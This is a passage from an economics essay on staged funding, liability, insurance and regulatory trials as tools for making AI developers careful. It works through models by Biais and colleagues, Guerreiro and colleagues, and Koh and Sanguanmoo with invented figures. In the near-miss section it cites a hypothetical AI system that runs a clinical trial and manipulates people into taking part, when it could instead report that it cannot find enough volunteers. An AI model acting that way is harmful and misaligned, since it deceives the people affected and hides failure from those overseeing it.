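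Bargaining power also affects how much a contract specifies. Bienz finds that founders and investors specify more in advance when they expect the founder to be in a weak position the next time the founder asks for money, although they can specify less when the project is unpredictable. A leading AI company with investors competing to fund it is in a strong position, and its research is hard to predict. Both factors should lead to few milestones in its contracts.

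### Pushing a weak project forward

Drug companies provide evidence on how firms decide whether to continue from one stage to the next. A new drug goes through three phases of human trials, and after each phase the company decides whether the results justify the next one. Phase I usually tests safety on fewer than 30 people, Phase II tests safety and effectiveness on up to a few hundred, and Phase III can involve thousands. In one sample of drugs from large companies, the average cost rose from about $15 million for Phase I to $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III.

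In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had many drugs, with early-stage companies that had yet to get a drug approved and typically had only one or two in development.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with large cash reserves |
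|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moving from Phase I to Phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moving from Phase II to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The small companies took more of their drugs into Phase II, and those drugs then did worse. Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple rule. Let p₂ be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of success, I₂ the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Shareholders want the trial to go ahead if

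p₂X − I₂ ≥ A.

The managers of a company with a single drug also gain something from continuing, such as keeping their jobs and the value of what they know about that drug. If this private benefit is worth b, they go ahead when

p₂X − I₂ + b ≥ A.

If X is $200 million (an invented figure), the trial costs $24 million and the drug would sell for $2 million, shareholders want to continue only when the chance of success is at least 13 per cent. A private benefit worth $10 million lowers the managers' threshold to 8 per cent. Over-optimism would have the same effect.

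The small companies may also have had weaker drugs or less skill at running trials, and earlier researchers attributed a similar pattern to experience. Weak drugs alone would not obviously lead a company to take more of them forward. They could still do poorly later if Phase I reveals little about effectiveness, and Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that it was less informative than they had hoped. The comparison by cash is more persuasive. Small companies with little money, which had to convince outsiders to pay for the trial, were only slightly more likely than mature ones to go on to Phase II. Cash-rich companies could pay for it themselves. This is not proof, because companies do not acquire cash at random, but it is what one would expect if outside money had acted as a check.

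An investor review between stages does little if the company already has the money for the next stage. An AI developer that raises enough for three training runs at once avoids two of these reviews. The result also complicates the idea that a valuable next stage makes a developer careful. The managers in this study had a great deal to lose if their drug was stopped, and because they made the decision themselves, that gave them a reason to continue. A valuable next stage encourages care when someone else decides whether the developer can proceed, but it can encourage the developer's own managers to overlook bad results when the decision is theirs.

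Zwart (2015), in *Funding real options under adverse selection and moral hazard*, reaches a related result in theory. A founder can see how good her project is, but her investor cannot, and she decides when to spend the investor's money on an irreversible next step, such as a large trial. Because she shares the gains and pays none of the cost, she wants to go ahead immediately. The investor can correct this by paying her while she waits. If her share of the project is α, the interest rate is r and the step costs I, the right payment is

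α · r · I per year.

For a founder with a 20 per cent share, a $50 million trial and an interest rate of 10 per cent, the fee comes to $1 million a year. An investor in an AI company could use such a fee to fund extra months of testing before a release. But a founder who is paid to wait can also do no work on the project in the meantime. When Zwart includes this problem, the best available contract again has her move too early. The AI investor would be paying for the extra months without knowing whether the developer spent them on testing.

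### When staging reduces effort

An investor who controls the next payment can use it to demand a larger share of the company. Economists call this hold-up, and a founder who expects it may work less from the start. If she expects the investor to reduce her share from 40 per cent to 20 before the company is sold, she expects an extra $100 of value to earn her $20 instead of $40.

Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, compared this loss with the benefits of staging in a computer model. A company needs money twice and is then sold, and the founder chooses how hard to work in each period. In one version, the first investor is the only source of the second payment and sets its terms. In another, the investor hands over all the money at the start and lets the founder decide whether to continue. She will usually continue even when the odds are poor,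 but for a wide range of assumptions both she and the investor were better off this way. The investor lost some money on projects that should have stopped, but gained more from the founder's extra effort.

A third arrangement, in which the investor commits at the start to bringing in others on competitive terms for the second payment, did better still. The founder no longer fears that the original investor will force worse terms on them, and the investors can still stop a bad project. In the model, this always beat paying everything up front. These results are numerical, so different assumptions could change them, and the model leaves out the more complex milestone contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg found.

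A regulator does not take a share of the company, so it has less to gain than an investor from pressing the developer for concessions. It could still use a pending approval to demand something unrelated to safety, such as cheap access for government departments or a promise to build a data centre in a particular region. If the developer expects to make such concessions however careful it has been, it gains less from reaching the next stage and so has less reason to take the care that would help it get there.

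The model's remedy applies less well to AI companies. Investors who compete to fund the second period will still refuse a project that will lose money, because they would bear the loss, but they have much less reason to refuse one that will make them money and endanger other people.

### Commercial milestones can penalise safety

In all these models, the investor wants the founder to make an effort that it cannot see. A founder who pockets the money makes success less likely, so a missed milestone is evidence that she did so. An AI developer can instead divert money from safety testing to product development. That may make commercial success more likely, and an investor who checks progress will see a company ahead of schedule.

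The incentive constraint from the previous section shows how this can turn staging against safety. Suppose again that the next tranche is worth $200 million to the developer, the discount factor is 0.95 and safety effort costs $20 million. The investor will pay if the product reaches a certain revenue by December. A careless developer has a 0.8 chance of reaching the target. A careful one has only a 0.7 chance, because testing delays the launch. Care now reduces the expected value of the next tranche by

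(0.8 − 0.7) × 0.95 × $200 million = $19 million.

Safety effort therefore costs the developer a total of $39 million, almost twice what it would cost without the milestone. A larger tranche would increase this extra cost.

Investors have good reason to care about safety, because a serious accident could drive away customers, bring lawsuits and wipe out an investment of billions. A large fund may also own shares in the banks and hospitals that an AI-assisted attack would hit. But an investor in a limited company can lose only what it put in, and a fund that owns a small part of the economy bears only a small part of the wider damage. Like customers, investors will therefore probably care least about a disaster that mainly hurts outsiders.

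Two of the largest AI financings announced in 2025 came with public conditions for the later payments. In the spring SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. About $10 billion was due first and the rest around the end of the year. SoftBank's published terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised into a more conventional for-profit company by then. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, though it also had other reasons for doing so. In September the chip maker Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, releasing the money as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia's computing equipment into operation.

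Neither of these published conditions concerned safety. SoftBank rewarded a change in the company's legal structure, and Nvidia would have rewarded building data centres, which also meant using more of Nvidia's products. There may be other clauses that outsiders have not seen, because a letter of intent is not a final contract and the full terms of private deals are usually not published. A secret safety clause could still influence the developer, but nobody outside the deal could check whether the investor enforced it.

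### Tying money to safety

Investors could add a safety condition to the kinds of contract they already use. In some of the contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors released money when the company had completed clinical tests. Investors in an AI company could similarly agree to release money when an outside laboratory has finished an agreed set of tests and the board has received the report. A court could establish whether both had happened.

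Such a clause rewards the developer for running the tests whatever they find, so the developer has no reason to avoid tests that might reveal faults. However, the developer would also be paid if the results were terrible. Requiring a good result would give it a stronger reason to fix the faults, but also a reason to choose easy tests.

Suppose the investor in the example adds an outside safety test to the revenue target and pays only if the developer meets both conditions. A careful developer passes the test with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are independent, the careful developer gets the money with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and the careless one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Care is then worth

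(0.665 − 0.48) × 0.95 × $200 million = about $35 million,

which is more than the $20 million it costs. The revenue target still pulls the other way, but the safety test outweighs it.

Investors who want this clause will be hard to find, because it would sometimes require them to withhold money from a company that had met its revenue target and was likely to make a profit, mainly for the benefit of strangers. Even an investor who had agreed to the clause would be tempted to waive it.

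A government or a charity has more reason to count those people's losses. Members of the proposed US-led alliance modelled on CERN, for instance, could treat unsafe work as failure when deciding whether to fund the next training run. If they judged only the system's abilities, their staged funding would reward the same things as a commercial milestone.

Public money gives little leverage over a developer that can easily raise money elsewhere. If another investor would replace the tranche on terms that leave the developer only $10 million worse off, a refusal costs it $10 million rather than $200 million. Under the same combined test, care is then worth less than $2 million to the developer, so it skips the care and saves the $20 million.

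## Rare disasters that the developer cannot pay for

The largest harms from AI could cost more than any developer owns. Lawyers call a company judgement-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that any single AI company would probably be judgement-proof after a large enough catastrophe. For comparison, it cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

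### Fines, damages and insurance

Let D be the harm a disaster would cause, A the most the developer can pay, and Δ the amount by which safety effort lowers the chance of the disaster. The effort then saves the developer

Δ · min(D, A).

Once D exceeds A, as in the earlier example of a single full release, a larger disaster gives the developer no extra reason to take care. Fines have the same limit, because the developer pays them from the same assets.

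Strict liability helps when nobody can see the developer's effort, because victims do not have to prove carelessness, but it does not give the developer any more money to pay them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

Insurance can raise the amount available to victims, up to a point. Trout uses about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly expects losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and calls larger disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, almost uninsurable. But insurance also protects the developer from paying for the damage. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed that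 if insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, a firm forced to insure its full liability takes no care.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company can pay. Together, the companies would have more money than any one of them, and each would have a reason to monitor the others. But a careless developer would still pay for only part of the harm it caused, because its rivals would share the excess.

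The remaining option is to limit the risky activity itself. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) studied liability for products such as self-driving cars, which can cause both ordinary accidents and, rarely, harm too large for full liability to be practical. They found that liability cannot produce a fully efficient outcome when safety research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case. This supports limits in general, but a reviewer also has to decide how large a deployment to allow and when to change it.

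### A model of rare accidents

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) shows how the permitted size of a risky activity should depend on its accident record. Its motivating examples include the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery and the bank losses of 2007 and 2008. In its model, an agent runs a project that earns a steady profit but occasionally has an accident that costs far more than the agent owns. The principal, who may be an investor, an insurer or society at large, bears the loss. In staged deployment, the developer is the agent and the reviewer acts for the principal.

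Accidents arrive at random, and the agent's hidden effort makes them rarer but does not eliminate them. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a boss fires only people who shirked, but here a careful agent can have an accident too, so ending the relationship after every accident would be wasteful. The principal instead controls the agent's pay and the size of the project, which it can shrink instantly but expand only gradually.

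The table gives the notation, with invented figures for an AI service. The unit of size is a million users.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Size of the project | 10 (million users) |
| λ | Accidents per year with effort | 0.05 |
| Δλ | Extra accidents per year without effort | 0.10 |
| B | What the agent gains per year from making no effort, per unit of size | $2 million |
| C | Harm from one accident, per unit of size | $100 million |
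| W | The agent's continuation value | $300 million |
| H | How far W falls after an accident | Chosen by the principal |

Effort is worthwhile for society if Δλ · C exceeds B. In the example, it prevents $10 million of expected harm a year for every million users and costs $2 million.

Over a short period dt, an agent that makes no effort gains X · B · dt. It also adds Δλ · dt to the chance of an accident, which would cost it H. Effort therefore pays when Δλ · H is at least X · B, or

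H ≥ X · b, where b = B / Δλ.

This is the incentive constraint from the earlier sections, with an accident in place of a failed review. In the example, b is $20 million, so with 10 million users an accident must cost the developer at least $200 million. That is much less than the $1 billion of harm the accident would do, because the penalty only has to outweigh what the developer saves by being careless.

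Limited liability adds a second condition. The agent's continuation value cannot fall below zero, so it can never lose more than it has:

W ≥ H.

Together the two conditions put a ceiling on size. X can be no larger than W / b, and this must still be true just after an accident, when W has fallen. If the principal imposes the smallest penalty that works, H = X · b, the agent is left with W − X · b. The new size X′ must then satisfy

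W − X · b ≥ X′ · b.

Writing w for W / X, the continuation value per unit of size, Biais and colleagues get the size rule

X′ = X · min(1, (w − b) / b).

The project shrinks after an accident only if w was below 2b, which means the agent could not have paid two penalties in a row. The principal imposes only the minimum penalty, because taking more from the agent now makes a costly cut to the project more likely later.

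### One accident by hand

The developer in the table has $300 million to lose and 10 million users. If an accident happens, it loses $200 million under the contract and has $100 million left. To deter carelessness with 10 million users, the penalty for the next accident would have to be another $200 million, which the developer no longer has. At $20 per user, the remaining $100 million is enough for only 5 million users, so the reviewer halves the service. With w = 30 before the accident, the formula also gives (30 − 20) / 20 = 0.5.

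A developer that started with $500 million would have had $300 million left after the accident, enough to keep all its users. A second accident soon afterwards would have forced it to reduce the number of users.

Either developer may have done everything right. If the contract works, the principal knows that the developer was careful and that the accident was bad luck. It must still impose the penalty, because otherwise the developer would have had no reason to be careful.

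Between accidents, W recovers. The agent is waiting for its pay, so the promised amount must grow at the agent's discount rate, ρ. The agent also needs compensation for the penalties that will sometimes hit it despite its care. While the principal pays nothing out, W therefore rises each year by

ρW + λH.

If ρ is 10 per cent, the developer that has just lost half its users regains $15 million a year at first. Of this, $10 million is 10 per cent of its remaining $100 million, and $5 million compensates for the 5 per cent chance of losing that $100 million. If it stays at 5 million users, it needs about five years without an accident before it could have another without losing more users. Few AI models stay in use that long, so the developer's accident record would have to carry over from one model to the next.

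### Probation, growth and pay

The best contract for the principal has two thresholds for w. Below the lower one, the agent is on probation and is not paid or allowed to expand the project. Once w passes the lower threshold, the project grows as fast as it can. The principal starts paying the agent only when w reaches the higher threshold, and stops paying at the next accident.

The principal delays growth because a larger project makes carelessness more profitable, so the agent must first have more to lose. It delays pay even longer because the agent can no longer lose money it has already received. Growth comes before pay because expansion also makes the project more valuable, which benefits both sides while the agent waits to be paid. If the principal could see the agent's effort, it would instead pay the impatient agent everything at the start.

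Applied to deployment, this means a developer would gain users the longer it went without an accident, and would lose some after an accident if it had too little left at stake. It would take profits out only after a long period without accidents. In many cases growth stops before cuts begin, so an accident could leave the number of users unchanged for a while.

Two details of the model weaken the comparison with a staged AI release. If expansion is cheap enough, probation disappears, and the project should grow continuously, even just after a cut. Adding users to an AI service may well be cheap once the developer has the computing capacity. Growth is then limited by a fixed maximum rate, which is lower than the principal's interest rate. Biais and colleagues justify this limit by the time it takes to build plants and train workers. An AI service can grow far faster than that, so a reviewer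 cannot use the model to decide whether to widen access over weeks or years.

The model also gives no reason to start with a small trial. In a version where the agent gets the best terms that still let the principal break even, a project worth starting begins at its full initial capacity. The case for starting small depends on not knowing which developers are trustworthy, as in Hua and Watson's model, but here the principal knows everything about the agent except its effort.

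Even an agent that is always careful can lose its business over time. If the project can grow only very slowly, repeated cuts eventually shrink it towards nothing. If accidents are rare enough relative to the possible growth, the project expands without limit, though still more slowly than it would if the principal could see the agent's effort.

### A reviewer that does not control pay

The principal in the model collects the profits and decides when to pay the agent. A regulator normally leaves the profits with the developer, so it has no wages to withhold and must use the cut itself as the penalty.

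Suppose each user is worth $50 in future profit to the developer, so its 10 million users are worth $500 million. To impose the necessary $200 million loss, the regulator has to take away 4 million users permanently after the first accident. The principal in the model would instead take the $200 million from the developer's future pay and leave the service at full size. If each user were worth only $15, even closing the service would cost the developer just $150 million, which is too little for the threat to work. Reducing the number of users would not help, because it would reduce what the developer has to lose in the same proportion.

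With a reserve fund, the reviewer can penalize the developer without immediately affecting users. *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which the firm holds cash reserves equal to W and buys insurance. After an accident, the firm pays b per unit of size from its reserves, and the insurer pays the rest. In the example, the developer would pay the first $200 million and the insurer the other $800 million.

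The premium depends on both the risk and the developer's reserves. The fair price of the cover is 5 per cent of $800 million, or $40 million a year. From this the insurer subtracts the reserves multiplied by the difference between the developer's discount rate and the interest rate. If the discount rate is 10 per cent and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a developer with $500 million in reserve gets $25 million off and pays $15 million. After an accident its reserves are $300 million and its premium rises to $25 million. The policy also requires the business to shrink if the reserves get too low.

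Biais and colleagues compare their size rule with the capital requirements that limit how much business a bank can do. They argue that such requirements should come with rules that tie managers' pay to a long track record and reduce it after large losses. An AI company could likewise hold back part of its executives' bonuses, so that a serious accident would cost both the shareholders and the people who set the testing budget.

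### When smaller does not mean safer

The size rule relies on carelessness becoming less profitable as the project shrinks. That is probably a good assumption for refinery inspections, because two plants take about twice as much checking as one. It is a poor assumption for one-off work such as dangerous-capability testing, because a smaller service needs almost as much testing as a larger one.

Suppose that skipping safety work saves the developer $10 million a year regardless of size, plus $1 million for every million users. At 10 million users it still saves $20 million, as before, and an accident must still cost it $200 million. But after an accident leaves it with $100 million, no smaller service is safe to allow, because the fixed saving alone requires a penalty of 10 / 0.10 = $100 million, all the developer has left. The reviewer would have to shut the service down or do the testing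 itself. Biais and colleagues assume that the gain from shirking is proportional to size. They expect their main results to survive a small departure from that assumption, but this doesn't cover a large fixed saving.

The harm in the model is also proportional to the size of the deployment. This is reasonable for an AI system that gives bad medical advice, where half as many users should mean roughly half as much harm. But one person with the right access might be enough to cause an epidemic, and halving the number of users at random might well not exclude that person. For that kind of risk, the reviewer should measure size by dangerous uses. The reviewer could leave ordinary access alone and restrict detailed help with virology to laboratories it has checked.

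### Accident rates, hidden accidents and losses nobody can absorb

The reviewer needs to know Δλ to set the penalty. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives the lack of a stable record of past damage as one reason insurers cannot currently cover extreme AI catastrophes, and a reviewer would have the same difficulty. A reviewer that believes effort prevents 0.10 accidents a year when the true figure is 0.05 will set the penalty at half the necessary level. The developer may also disagree with the reviewer about the risk, as the next section discusses.

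Preventing carelessness about very rare disasters takes very large penalties. Suppose effort lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and carelessness still saves $2 million per million users. Then b is $2 billion per million users, and a developer with 10 million users must have $20 billion to lose. A developer with $300 million to lose could serve only 150,000 people. This limit is severe entirely because effort has so little effect on the accident rate. A reviewer who sets the penalty too low will not discover the mistake from years without an accident.

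The model also assumes that everyone sees each accident. With $200 million at stake, a developer has a strong reason to conceal an accident or blame it on a customer. It may also prefer not to find out about harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can divert resources from product development to investigating whether its product is harmful. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market, and can fine the firm only if it has proof of harm.

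Figueroa and colleagues find that a firm has no reason to investigate whether its product is harmful if the regulator always makes efficient decisions. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves the product on the market unless someone proves it harmful, so investigating can only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown safety and sets fines so high that a firm that reveals the harm keeps no profit, so the firm again gains nothing from investigating. To get the firm to investigate, the regulator has to accept some inefficient decisions, such as smaller fines when the expected harm is large. Figueroa and colleagues assume that the product cannot easily be changed once its harm is known. A developer that can repair its model has more reason to look for faults, but it may still keep quiet about what it finds.

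A size rule could include a similar concession for developers that report accidents promptly. A developer that does so might lose $200 million, while one that conceals the accident would lose everything if caught. The reviewer would still need its own sources, such as hospitals, security firms and employees, because the larger penalty deters concealment only if concealed accidents are sometimes discovered.

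Finally, the principal in the model has unlimited funds and always keeps its promises. A real government can absorb a $1 billion accident, but not the permanent collapse of a society. A later section covers whether a real reviewer would keep a promise to cut access that millions of people depend on.

### If the first disaster is irreversible

Scaling down deployment after a catastrophe doesn't help the people already harmed, but the threat of scaling down can make a developer careful beforehand if it expects to survive and expects someone to enforce the cut. If the disaster would also destroy the company or its market, the developer would lose its continuation value whatever the reviewer does, so the threat gives it no additional reason to be careful.

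A reviewer can partly solve this problem by reacting to near misses. Suppose a careful developer has one near miss every two years and a careless one has three in the same period, so effort prevents one a year. With the original savings from carelessness, b is $2 million and the penalty at 10 million users is $20 million. That is a thousandth of the $20 billion needed for the very rare disaster, and most developers could pay it.

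Liability law could use near misses in a similar way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. One of its examples is a system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting that it cannot find enough volunteers. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a related proposal in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview about letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. If there are typically a hundred near misses for each $50 billion disaster, charging a developer $500 million for each near miss costs it as much on average as paying for the disaster in full, and the developer is much more likely to have $500 million than $50 billion.

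This works only if the same effort prevents both the near misses and the catastrophe. Chen and Hua found that making a company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage it from giving its products too much autonomy. The right liability rule can also produce efficient safety research if that research reduces risk generally. But a filter that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen does not prevent coding mistakes, so large penalties for coding mistakes give a developer no extra reason to build one. The reviewer would need near misses of the same kind as the catastrophe, such as cases in which users got part of the way to a weapon before someone stopped them. Some catastrophes may have no such near misses, in which case no accident record can justify expansion and the reviewer has to rely on evidence from before release, backed by strict limits on the dangerous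 use itself.

### Harm that appears years later

Some damage is discovered only years later. An attacker might use a model to plant a flaw in widely used software in 2027, and the flaw might go unnoticed until 2032. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a developer counts a loss in five years as about 61 per cent of the same loss today, so the $200 million penalty in the first example would have to be about $330 million to have the same effect.

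By the time a flaw causes a disaster, the developer may have paid its profits to shareholders or gone bankrupt. The reviewer could require the developer to keep its reserves for five years after each release, as long as a court could still trace the flaw to its model. If the developer values money at 10 per cent a year and the reserves earn 5, locking up $330 million costs it about $16.5 million a year, which a small company may not be able to afford.

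Delays before harm appears also make a developer's safety record a weaker basis for expanding access. If a type of harm usually takes three years to appear, a clean record in 2030 mostly reflects how careful the developer was up to 2027. A reviewer that expands access every few months based on such a record could approve a dozen stages before it sees the results of the first.

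## When the developer knows more about the risk than the reviewer

A developer may have tested its model as thoroughly as anyone could ask and still disagree with the reviewer about its safety. Its staff have worked with the model for months, and much of what they have learned is not written down. The reviewer cannot tell whether their confidence comes from knowledge or wishful thinking, and more safety effort would not settle the disagreement.

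Most economic models of staged AI release study a developer who knows more about the risk than the reviewer, not one whose safety effort is hidden. In these models, the system is either harmful or not, the developer cannot change that, and the reviewer decides how widely to allow it while people find out. The models therefore mostly support staging as a way to learn whether a system is harmful.

### A limited trial, then a decision

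*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer over two periods, a short run and a long run. In the first period the developer sells its system to m people. Each user gets a benefit worth v, net of any harm to themselves, and the developer charges v. Each user also causes a total harm of h to other people, and nobody knows h at the start. In the second period the system can be released to the whole population of N people or withdrawn completely, in which case it does no further harm.

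The first period may reveal how large h is. The chance of that depends on the number of users:

π(m) = (m/κ)^α if m < κ, and 1 if m ≥ κ.

Here κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and α, between zero and one, sets how likely a smaller trial is to give one. With α = ½, a trial with κ/4 users gives an answer half the time.

If the expected harm is less than v, the best policy is to release the system to everyone at once. If it is more, each trial user costs society E[h] − v on average, but the trial may show that the system is worth releasing after all. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best trial size is

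m* = κ · min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}.

Λ compares the future benefit of an answer with the immediate cost of a trial user:

Λ = [β/(1−β)] · E[max(v − ĥ, 0)] / (E[h] − v),

where β is the weight on the long run and ĥ is the harm people will expect once they have the answer.

Take an invented case with 100 million people and a benefit of $100 per user. The reviewer thinks h is equally likely to be $20 or $980, so the expected harm is $500 and each trial user costs society $400 on average. If h turns out to be $20, full release is worth $80 per person. There is an even chance of that, so the answer is worth $40 per person in advance. If both periods count equally, Λ is 40/400, or 0.1. With κ at 10 million and α = ½, the best trial has

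10 million × (½ × 0.1 × 10)² = 2.5 million users.

This trial costs society an expected $1 billion. It has a 50 per cent chance of producing an answer worth $4 billion, so its average benefit is $2 billion before costs. A trial of 10 million people would certainly produce the answer but would cost $4 billion, as much as the answer is worth. After a trial of the best size, the system reaches full release only one time in four, because the reviewer withdraws it if the news is bad or if there is no news.

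The result depends heavily on how easily a trial can reveal the harm. If only use by all 100 million people would guarantee an answer, the best trial under the formula shrinks to 250,000 people and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing anything. Rare disasters are probably closer to this case. If one user in 100 million causes a disaster each year, a year-long trial with 2.5 million users has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including such a user.

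### Why taxes fall short

A developer that bears none of the harm to others would sell to all 100 million people immediately. Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer and the reviewer had the same beliefs, charging the developer for the harm that actually occurred would be enough to make it choose the same trial and release as the reviewer.

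Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is more optimistic than the reviewer, and that neither changes its mind just because the other disagrees. In the example, a developer that is 95 per cent sure that h is $20 expects to pay $68 per user. It would release the system to everyone at once, even if it had to pay for all the harm. By the reviewer's estimate, society would lose $40 billion in the first period.

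The reviewer could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm it expects. The charge would be $500 for each trial user and, if the trial gave an answer, $20 or $980 for each user afterwards. The developer would then make the right decision in the second period. But it would still want too large a trial, about 9 million users, because it expects good news and so values the answer at $76 per person instead of $40.

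To correct this, the reviewer would have to add a charge that depended on the developer's optimism. For a trial of 2.5 million people, the extra charge would be $1.8 billion for this developer and nothing for one that shared the reviewer's beliefs, so every developer would claim to share those beliefs. A single tax rate does not work either, because optimistic and pessimistic developers would respond with trials of different sizes.

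The developer also earns only $100 from each trial user, so it may be unable to pay $500. Guerreiro and colleagues examine a version in which the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue. Under this cap, a developer in this example loses no money by adding trial users, so it wants a trial large enough to guarantee an answer.

### Limiting the trial and deciding afterwards

The reviewer can avoid these problems by limiting the trial to 2.5 million people and then deciding itself whether to allow full release. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large, so they all choose exactly 2.5 million, and the reviewer doesn't need to know what any of them believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the social optimum. A tax can do the same only if it works like the limit, for instance by taking all the revenue of a developer that chooses a different trial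 size.

The policy still works if the developer has limited liability or if users overlook the harm a system does to them. The developer can charge such users for benefits they are not really getting, so without regulation it would release even more harmful systems.

The reviewer doesn't need to commit in advance here, because it refuses full release only when refusal looks best after the trial. It never has to carry out a threat it would prefer to drop, whereas rewarding hidden effort depends on such threats.

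However, Guerreiro and colleagues measure the social optimum by the reviewer's beliefs, and the reviewer may be wrong. If the developer in the example is right to be 95 per cent sure, immediate full release is worth $10.8 billion over the two periods, compared with $3.9 billion for a limited trial followed by a decision. If the reviewer is right, the limited trial gains $1 billion and immediate release loses $36 billion. The reviewer's caution is worth its cost here because the potential loss is so large. With a milder risk, an overly pessimistic reviewer could do more damage than an optimistic developer.

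Guerreiro and colleagues describe the two sides' beliefs as honest disagreement, and they do not intend their trial to reveal which developers are trustworthy. They think charging the developer for actual harm can work well if it knows much more than the reviewer and the two otherwise largely agree, because the developer will use what it knows. This approach only works if courts can trace the harm and the developer can pay for it, so it helps little with the largest disasters.

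They apply the same reasoning to American and European policy. The United States relies on lawsuits after harm occurs, which makes sense if companies understand the risks best. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and provides for supervised trials, which is closer to their proposal. The American half of the comparison in their May 2026 paper was soon out of date, because the following month officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners.

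Other economists have studied companies that do know more than the regulator. According to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), Callander and Li found in an earlier version of their paper that competition between such companies makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them. The regulator then becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations.

### Sandboxes with a hard limit

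A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015 so that firms could test new financial products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, make a theoretical case for something similar. In their model, the developer learns privately about its technology while developing it, and the reviewer doesn't know what the developer has learned or even whether there is anything to learn. The reviewer therefore looks for the rule with the best worst case across every way the developer might learn.

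Let l be the level of the technology, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of people who use it. The level can rise but never fall. Given the same beliefs, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the reviewer does. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the reviewer can get the best guarantee by charging a fixed fee λ for taking part and setting a hard limit L:

φ(l) = λ if l ≤ L, and +∞ if l > L,

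where φ(l) is the total the developer pays for reaching level l. The limit maximises the combined expected payoff of the developer and society, given what both believe at the start. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going that far.

Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra to go further. If the fee rose with each step, the developer might stop just to save money. With a fixed fee, it stops early only when it has learned something bad. The developer is keener to continue than the reviewer, so the reviewer would want to stop then too.

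The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where a developer is confident enough to continue but a reviewer with the same information would stop. Suppose a developer gains $1 million per unit of the level l if the technology is good and loses $1 million per unit if it is bad. If it is 51 per cent confident that the technology is good, it will go as far as it can. But if a bad technology also does $10,000 × l² of harm to other people, society expects to lose $290,000 at level 10. At level 100, society expects to lose $47 million, while the developer still expects to gain $2 million.

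Koh and Sanguanmoo also derive the worst case without a hard limit. For a wide range of rules, including a tax that rises steadily with l, it is a technology whose dangers show up as occasional bad news. Each step without bad news makes the developer just confident enough to take another, and in some of their examples society's potential loss has no bound. An AI developer could follow this pattern if it treated every release without an accident as a reason for a larger one.

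The limit also stops developers that have excellent private reasons to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a reviewer concerned with the worst case cannot set charges that distinguish these developers from weakly optimistic ones. If the reviewer also learns, it should move the limit when its own beliefs change, but not merely because a developer is confident. A reviewer with little expertise will therefore hold back good technologies for longer.

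In an extension, the developer chooses how many resources to put into learning about the risk. The same kind of rule still gives the best guarantee, because the worst case is a developer that decides learning would take too many resources and learns nothing. The rule limits what an ignorant developer can do, but it doesn't give that developer any new reason to investigate.

### Waiting or learning from use

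People can learn about a technology by using it more widely, which economists call learning by doing. They can also learn by waiting, for example while independent researchers study it or slow side effects appear. The right speed for a release can depend on which kind of learning matters more.

Acemoglu and Lensman studied the case where the risk of disaster becomes clearer over time regardless of what developers do. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of their work, this gives society a reason to delay. Gans found that learning through use can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible.

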